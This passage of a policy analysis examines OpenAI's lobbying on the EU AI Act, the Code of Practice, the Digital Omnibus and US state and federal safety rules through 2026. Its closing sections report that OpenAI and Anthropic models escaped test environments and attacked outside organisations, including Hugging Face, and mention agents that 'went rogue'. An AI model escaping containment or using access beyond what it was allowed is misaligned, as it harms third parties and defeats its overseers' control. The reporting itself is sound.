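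In October 2023, negotiators were considering regular checks by outside auditors for the most capable models, Corporate Europe Observatory reported. The adopted Act leaves evaluation to the provider and doesn't require an outside auditor. Altman had told the US Senate that independent audits were very important, and OpenAI could have pressed for them in Brussels. The published trilogue papers don't show whether it did.

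Corporate Europe Observatory later wrote that the December deal had "severely watered down" the binding duties. That is largely true for smaller models when compared with the Parliament's draft, which would have required every provider of a foundation model to deal with foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. The adopted Act requires a risk assessment only for models with systemic risk. OpenAI's best models were in that group, so the change helped a young company with smaller models more than it helped OpenAI.

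### The exemption from high-risk status

The other big change was to the rules for products built on these models. Under the Commission's 2021 proposal, a system used in one of the areas listed in Annex III was automatically high-risk. The Parliament's draft let a provider opt out by notifying the authorities that its system posed no significant risk. During the trilogue, the Commission proposed a "filter", a set of conditions that providers would apply to their own systems, and negotiators accepted it in principle in October 2023.

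Article 6 of the adopted Act has four such conditions. A system on the Annex III list can escape high-risk status if it

- performs a narrow procedural task;
- improves the result of work a person has already finished;
- detects patterns in past decisions without replacing or influencing them unless a person reviews the result properly;
- does preparatory work for an assessment.

Meeting one condition is enough to keep a system out of the high-risk category, provided it poses no significant risk of harm. The provider makes this assessment itself, but the Act as adopted in 2024 required it to document the assessment, register the system and show the documentation to the authorities on request. A system that profiles individual people is always high-risk.

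In the White Paper, OpenAI had wanted to keep its models out of the high-risk category when they helped someone draft a job description or exam questions. Under the adopted Act, both uses would probably be exempt as preparatory work. Software that scores job applicants might have escaped the category under the looser clause OpenAI proposed, but it would have a hard time doing so under the Act, because scoring people on their personal data is profiling.

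More than a hundred civil society organisations objected that the October version let a company decide for itself whether the law applied to it. The Parliament's own legal service also warned that it left "wide room to producers to decide autonomously". The later duties to document and register only partly address these objections, since an authority would still have to find a company's wrong assessment after the product was on sale. Many companies had pushed for this flexibility, so OpenAI can be held responsible for only a small part of the result. Uber, for instance, complained to the Commission about classing all AI used in employment as high-risk.

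### Drafting the Code of Practice

The Act left much of the detail on general-purpose models to a Code of Practice. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it meets its duties under the Act. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting from September 2024, and about a thousand people attended the opening session.

In April 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, a German group with similar aims, published an investigation based on insider interviews and leaked lobby papers. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, developers of general-purpose models attended separate workshops with the experts chairing the drafting. The invited companies reportedly included fifteen from the United States, among them OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Anthropic.

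About 350 other organisations could take part only in working groups and crowded plenary sessions. They submitted questions beforehand through an app, where other participants could vote for them. During meetings, they could react with emojis but could not unmute themselves or write comments. Civil society got its own workshop only after the third draft, when the organisers said only minor changes were still possible.

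The Commission denied any "structural favouring". Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that all participants had used the same channels and had an equal chance to contribute, according to Kroet, in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*. That is hard to reconcile with the Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers in Code of Practice* (2024), which announced workshops for providers in addition to the meetings open to everyone. The Commission gave the sensible reason that the Code was mainly addressed to these companies. It also promised to share the workshop minutes with all participants, but the campaigners' sources said that they never received any.

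The two groups then compared the second and third drafts:

| Subject | Second draft | Third draft |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | A systemic risk that providers must assess | A risk for "potential consideration" |
| Datasets obtained from others | Carry out copyright checks | Make "reasonable efforts" to obtain adequate information |
| Infringing uses of the model | Prohibit them | Make "reasonable efforts" to reduce the risk of infringing output |

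Google and Microsoft had used identical words to ask for the change on discrimination, and both had complained about the copyright measures. That the change followed their requests is decent evidence of influence, though the companies were not alone in pressing for a lighter Code. The US government wrote to the Commission to criticise the Code, and the Commission was by then promising "innovation-friendly" enforcement of the Act.

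On OpenAI, the study shows only that the company was invited to the workshops. It quotes no OpenAI lobby paper and attributes none of the changes to the company. OpenAI had the privileged access that the campaigners complained about, but they didn't show how the company used it.

### The complaint about the Commission's consultants

The groups also objected to the firms the Commission had hired to help with the drafting. These were the French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank. Wavestone was helping French companies adopt Microsoft's Copilot assistant and won a Microsoft partner award in 2024. Intellera belonged to Accenture, which sells AI services, and Google, Meta and Microsoft were paying members of the think tank.

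In June 2025 the groups announced a complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. The groups argued that the Commission should have rejected contractors with a commercial interest in the rules, according to Kroet's *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*. The Commission had not answered the groups' questions, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025).

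Insiders told the campaigners that the consultants organised meetings and reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. Summarising comments gives some influence over which arguments the drafters notice. But Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the campaigners consulted, said that such ties don't automatically amount to a conflict of interest.

There appears to be no published decision on this complaint. In October 2026 the Ombudsman closed a different case about the Code, which did not address the consultants. A member of the Parliament had complained that the Code omitted some of the record-keeping on energy use that the Act requires of providers, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies*. When Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho closed the case, she encouraged the Commission to fulfil the Act's aims on energy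 data, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026).

### Signatures as leverage

Shortly before the Code was finished, Paul Nemitz, a former director at the Commission, and Amin Oueslati of The Future Society, a think tank, argued in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (2025) that a voluntary code was easy to weaken. They said the Commission had come to measure the Code's success by how many big companies signed it, so a company could win concessions by hinting that it might refuse.

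They thought the Commission was giving up its advantage. The Act binds the companies whether or not they sign the Code, which the Commission can make official without their signatures. They also expected companies to "complain, then comply", as Google did after insisting that it could not handle requests under Europe's right to be forgotten. They wrote that such lobbying contradicts the companies' claims to act in the public interest. They criticized "a small number of leading US companies" but didn't name OpenAI or cite anything it asked for.

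OpenAI benefited from late access to the EU's code of practice. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI model providers invited to key meeting on EU code of practice*, reported that the Commission had invited companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to see the final version on 2 July, eight days before it was published. Five members of the European Parliament, including Benifei and van Sparrentak, then complained that the Commission had allowed last-minute cuts to public transparency and weaker provisions on risk. Andrews, in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, reported that they asked why the Commission had not consulted the Parliament when most providers had reportedly received the full text.

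Benifei also said he and his colleagues had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright in the final draft, so the campaigners' findings about the third draft don't all apply to the finished Code. An industry association still found the Code too prescriptive.

### OpenAI's decision to sign

OpenAI announced in July 2025 that it intended to sign the Code of Practice if the AI Board, which represents the member states, approved the current version. The company said in *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe* that signing reflected its commitment to providing "capable, accessible, and secure AI models" for Europeans. It said the Code reinforced its existing practices, such as publishing safety reports with major releases and having outside experts test its models. Euronews (2025) reported that the Commission named the first 26 signatories on 1 August, including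 OpenAI. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

Signing counts against the idea that OpenAI opposed all European regulation. OpenAI accepted all three chapters of a code that Meta rejected, including the one on systemic risk. But signing also brought practical benefits. The European Commission promised signatories less paperwork and, for the first year, said it would treat those that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. Bertuzzi wrote in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could also expect smaller fines. And if companies had already got the Code weakened, their willingness to sign it is unsurprising. A civil society participant had told the campaigners that officials would give the companies "enough to get them to sign".

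In the same announcement, OpenAI asked for a change of direction. "Too often in Europe, the limelight has been taken by regulation," it wrote, before setting out plans for data centres, schools and government partnerships. It wanted compliance to be as simple as possible for European start-ups, and it urged the EU to assess how its rules affected AI adoption and the supply of energy and training data.

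## OpenAI's policy positions and its critics, September 2025 to December 2026

After announcing that it would sign the Code of Practice, OpenAI asked the EU to simplify the rules for AI and to be stricter with much larger companies. In September 2025 it called for action against Google, Microsoft and Apple, which it competes with or relies on. This request shows that OpenAI had no general objection to the EU using its powers, although companies ordinarily want tough enforcement against their rivals and light duties for themselves.

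### Simplification and the Digital Omnibus

In its first policy blueprint for the EU, in 2025, OpenAI called on policymakers to "reset and rethink" their approach to regulating AI, according to PYMNTS's *AI Regulations*. Later that year it published *Hacktivate AI*, a collection of policy ideas. One would give small and medium-sized companies until 2030 to experiment with AI before the AI Act applied to them in full. The Decoder pointed out that this would also help companies that sell AI tools, because more businesses would start using them.

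OpenAI's *EU Economic Blueprint 2.0* (2026), published in January, was milder in tone. Most of it is about getting Europeans to make fuller use of AI. On regulation, OpenAI asked for "continued discipline around regulatory simplification" and wanted any new law to meet a high bar. It proposed a one-year effort to align the definitions and thresholds in the EU's digital laws, and wanted countries to recognise each other's safety tests. But it also wanted providers to be required to demonstrate real protections, such as parental controls and tools against child abuse material. OpenAI mentioned twice that it was the first American AI company to sign the Code of Practice.

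The blueprint's main political request was support for the Digital Omnibus, which the Commission proposed in November 2025. EESC's *Digital Omnibus* describes it as two regulations, one amending the EU's AI rules and the other its data rules. The AI part, adopted in 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems until at least December 2027. OpenAI called such efforts "essential" and welcomed the Commission's steps to "ease compliance timelines for local players".

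OpenAI also lobbied on the package directly by responding to the Commission's public consultation, and it linked to that response from the blueprint. The blueprint itself does not show that OpenAI specifically asked for the high-risk delay. The delay mainly helps companies, including some OpenAI customers, that build products such as hiring tools. It did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models, which bind OpenAI directly.

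### What the lobbying registers show

The Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), OpenAI's entry in the German lobby register, lists spending of €180,001 to €190,000 on lobbying the federal parliament and government in 2025. Six named lobbyists together did the equivalent of a quarter of one full-time job, or about two working weeks each that year, so a good part of the money probably went on something other than their salaries.

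OpenAI said its aims were a German AI safety institute and a "competitive" implementation of the AI Act in Germany. It disclosed that it also lobbied through third parties, but didn't name them. One was the consultancy GC Germany, which contacted members of the Bundestag, their staff and ministry officials on OpenAI's behalf, according to the Bundestag's *Umsetzung des EU AI Acts (2024/1689) in nationale Gesetzgebung* (2025). OpenAI also belongs to Bitkom, the association that in 2022 opposed covering general-purpose AI. In Ireland, a return on Lobbying.ie lists two to five meetings, including a visit to OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters by a delegation under Simon Harris, the deputy prime minister.

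The sums declared for lobbying in Brussels are much larger, though they aren't comparable with OpenAI's German budget, which covers one country. *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026), a joint report by LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory, covers companies and associations that declare at least €1 million a year for EU lobbying. The 23 biggest tech spenders declared €73 million in total, 58% more than in 2020. Meta declared at least €10 million, Amazon €9 million, Apple €8 million and Microsoft €7 million.

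The two groups blame the Digital Omnibus on Big Tech lobbying. They counted 114 companies and nine civil society organisations among the 138 participants in five Commission workshops on the package. Their account of tech lobbying discusses Meta, Google and Microsoft but not OpenAI, so it provides evidence about the industry and little about OpenAI in particular.

Joining the EU register is voluntary. Companies report their own spending in broad bands, and nobody can fine them for getting it wrong. LobbyControl suspects widespread under-reporting, and nine lobbies corrected their figures after the two groups complained in 2025, adding €2.45 million in total. But the same review also led to about €45 million in reductions and deleted entries, so the register had overstated some spending too.

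More seriously, a register doesn't show what a company asked for. "Competitive" implementation of the AI Act could mean clearer guidance or weaker duties. TIME could compare OpenAI's public and private positions in 2023 because it had the White Paper, and a budget figure doesn't allow that comparison.

### The call for mandatory American rules

On 9 September 2026, OpenAI asked the US Congress for "mandatory, capability-based" safety regulation. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane (2026), called for common tests, independent assessments, stronger cybersecurity and clear rules for reporting incidents. Developers would have to monitor their models for behaviour that violates human intent. If a model broke into another organisation's systems during development or testing, its developer would have to notify that organisation promptly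 in writing. Lehane also called for shared ways to measure progress towards "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build more capable successors.

Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, also lists a compulsory alignment evaluation before deployment among OpenAI's requests to Congress. But Lehane said OpenAI had introduced this evaluation for its own GPT-6 Astra model, and he did not ask Congress to require it.

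Lehane said the change came because AI had become much more capable. He cited Astra and early evidence that AI was speeding up AI research, and wrote that OpenAI now supported some state bills it had previously not endorsed because of "the recent jump in capabilities". Shah (2026), in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, noted that the call came after some of OpenAI's agents had gone rogue. Lehane did not mention those incidents by name, although his proposal for written notice fits them closely.

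Euronews' *OpenAI makes U-turn and calls for binding national AI safety rules* (2026) takes the call for a reversal. That is fair for the state bills, but OpenAI had favoured binding national rules before, when Altman testified to the Senate in 2023. The two proposals compare as follows with what the AI Act already requires of the most capable models:

| Subject | Altman, May 2023 | Lehane, September 2026 | AI Act |
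|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | A licence that an agency can withdraw | No licence, but shared "safety bars" for slowing or stopping development | No licence, but developers must notify the Commission |
| Testing | Specific safety tests before deployment | Common testing requirements | Developers must evaluate their models |
| Outside checks | Independent audits | Independent assessments | None required by the Act itself |
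| Incidents | Not among his main proposals | Reports of serious incidents, plus written notice to organisations whose systems a model breaches | Reports of serious incidents to the authorities |
| Cybersecurity | Not among his main proposals | Stronger protections | Developers must protect their models |
| Who is covered | Developers of models more powerful than those of 2023 | The "handful of well-resourced laboratories" at the frontier | Providers of models with systemic risk |

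The 2026 proposal drops the licence that Altman had proposed. Its "safety bars" could be just as strong if a regulator decided when a model failed to meet them, or very weak if the company decided for itself, and Lehane did not say who would decide. However, the proposal would apply to OpenAI's current models, unlike Altman's licensing scheme.

OpenAI was asking Washington for different duties from those it was trying to remove in Brussels, although Stanciuc described its list as close to what Brussels had "just agreed to thin out". The delay in the Omnibus, which OpenAI had praised, was for high-risk systems. OpenAI's list resembles the EU's duties for powerful models, which the Commission gained the power to enforce in August 2026, and OpenAI had signed the Code that spells out those duties.

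OpenAI compares less favourably on independent assessments. Its January blueprint asked only for countries to recognise one another's tests, and didn't ask the EU to add independent assessments to the AI Act.

### The argument about venue

Critics could point to more cases in the United States in which OpenAI responded to one rule by recommending another. In 2024 it opposed SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest models, arguing that such rules should be federal. In March 2025 it asked the federal government to override state AI laws that risked "bogging down innovation", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* (2025).

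In August 2025, while California was considering another safety bill, SB 53, OpenAI urged Governor Gavin Newsom to align state rules with "emerging global standards" such as those in the EU's AI Act, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants California to Take the Lead in Setting a National Standard* (2025). Weeks earlier, the company had complained that regulation got too much attention in Europe.

Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, argues that OpenAI's positions are consistent once you ask "who holds the pen". On this view, OpenAI will accept binding rules, even strict ones, as long as it can help write them, and it moves between state capitals and Washington depending on where it can do so. This explanation is subtler than the conclusion that OpenAI always prefers a rule other than the one proposed.

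OpenAI openly calls its approach "reverse federalism", in which states pass similar laws that Congress later turns into a national standard. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* describes the state campaign as a backup plan for a deadlocked Congress. OpenAI said in Lehane's *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (July 2026) that it was laying the groundwork for "a US-led global framework". The EU already had binding rules for the most capable models by then, so OpenAI was hoping the global standard would come from the US instead.

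OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint proposed a federal law that would require risk evaluations, independent audits, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, among other things, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. In exchange, Congress would override state laws on frontier safety. Mowshowitz thought this deal could be acceptable if the details were good. Lehane did not mention the override in September, when he promised to keep up "momentum in the states".

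Critics also cite Leading the Future, a super PAC (a group that can spend unlimited sums on US elections). Stan reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz back super PACs that want a national framework to override state rules. In his hostile commentary *The Shell Game*, Anthony Maio puts the Leading the Future network at $125 million and reports that OpenAI denies any connection with it. Brockman's money is not the company's, and the group's positions should not all be attributed to OpenAI, but OpenAI's own blueprint also supports overriding state laws.

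### OpenAI's support for stricter state laws

OpenAI's actions in the states in 2026 are the best evidence against the critics. It endorsed Illinois's SB 315, which requires outside audits of AI developers as well as the reporting that California and New York require. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, a critic of the company, told Politico that he was pleasantly surprised. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which was already law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). OpenAI would not have made that request if it always wanted some other rule, because SB 53 already applied to it.

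Constantin also reports that OpenAI had originally opposed SB 53. Lehane did not mention this in September, when he listed SB 53 among the laws OpenAI "has supported".

The four California bills that OpenAI endorsed in September are weaker evidence than the number suggests, because three of them put their main burdens on somebody else:

- SB 813 sets up a process for approving organisations that assess AI risks.
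- AB 1405 regulates AI auditors.
- AB 1864 makes companies that synthesise genes screen for biological threats.
- SB 1119 requires chatbot companies to protect children, with age checks, risk assessments and independent audits.

Only SB 1119 would clearly impose new duties on a company like OpenAI. Even when endorsing SB 813, Lehane wrote that OpenAI would prefer independent assessments to be a federal requirement. California's "Adam's Law" on chatbots is named after a teenager who died by suicide after consulting ChatGPT. In *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*, Forlini (2026) presents OpenAI's role in negotiating the law as a sign of a new approach to state regulation. OpenAI's role also fits Stan's argument, since a company that helps negotiate a law has some influence over its wording.

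That is both a strength and a weakness of the argument about venue, because companies rarely endorse bills they had no chance to influence, so almost any endorsement would confirm it. A better test would be whether OpenAI accepts state laws stricter than the federal one after Congress has acted. Lehane wrote that harmonising the rules "does not mean freezing requirements in place", but if federal law overrode state laws, Congress would decide when the requirements changed. The simpler charge that OpenAI always prefers a different rule was plausible in 2025 but is wrong about 2026.

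In Europe, OpenAI defends itself mainly by pointing to its compliance. In July 2026, it described two documents that it uses to put its commitments into practice. Its Preparedness Framework sets out how the company identifies and manages serious risks, and its Frontier Governance Framework explains how its safety and security practices match legal requirements, including the Code of Practice. This is the company's own account, so it is better evidence of what OpenAI has promised than of what it does.

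IAPP reported that OpenAI also gave the Commission access to a new model while officials were studying the cybersecurity risks of advanced AI. According to The Decoder, a Commission spokesman praised OpenAI for "proactively offering" access, in contrast to slower talks with its rival Anthropic. The AI Office could use this cooperation, though it is easier for a company to offer access to a model it chooses than to answer questions about a failure.

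### The Commission's questions about escaped agents

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

In October, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, said that the AI Office had sent requests for information on security, external evaluation and the monitoring of model use. The documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered were insufficient in the office's view, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays Euronews' reporting. Euronews' original article, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), raised the question of whether the AI Act covers models that escape during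 testing.

Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to the incidents. The Act exempts research, and both companies were testing their models when the incidents happened. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the exemption applies, the EU's rules for the most capable models may not cover some of the most dangerous moments in their development.

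In September, OpenAI proposed that American law require notice of break-ins that happen "during development or evaluation", so it evidently thinks regulation should cover testing. There is no public evidence that it has told the Commission that testing falls outside the AI Act. If it did, it would be opposing in the EU the kind of regulation it had requested in the US, and the conflict would be more direct than anything in the White Paper.

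Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. As of 6 December, the Commission had confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was "currently assessing the replies", according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.
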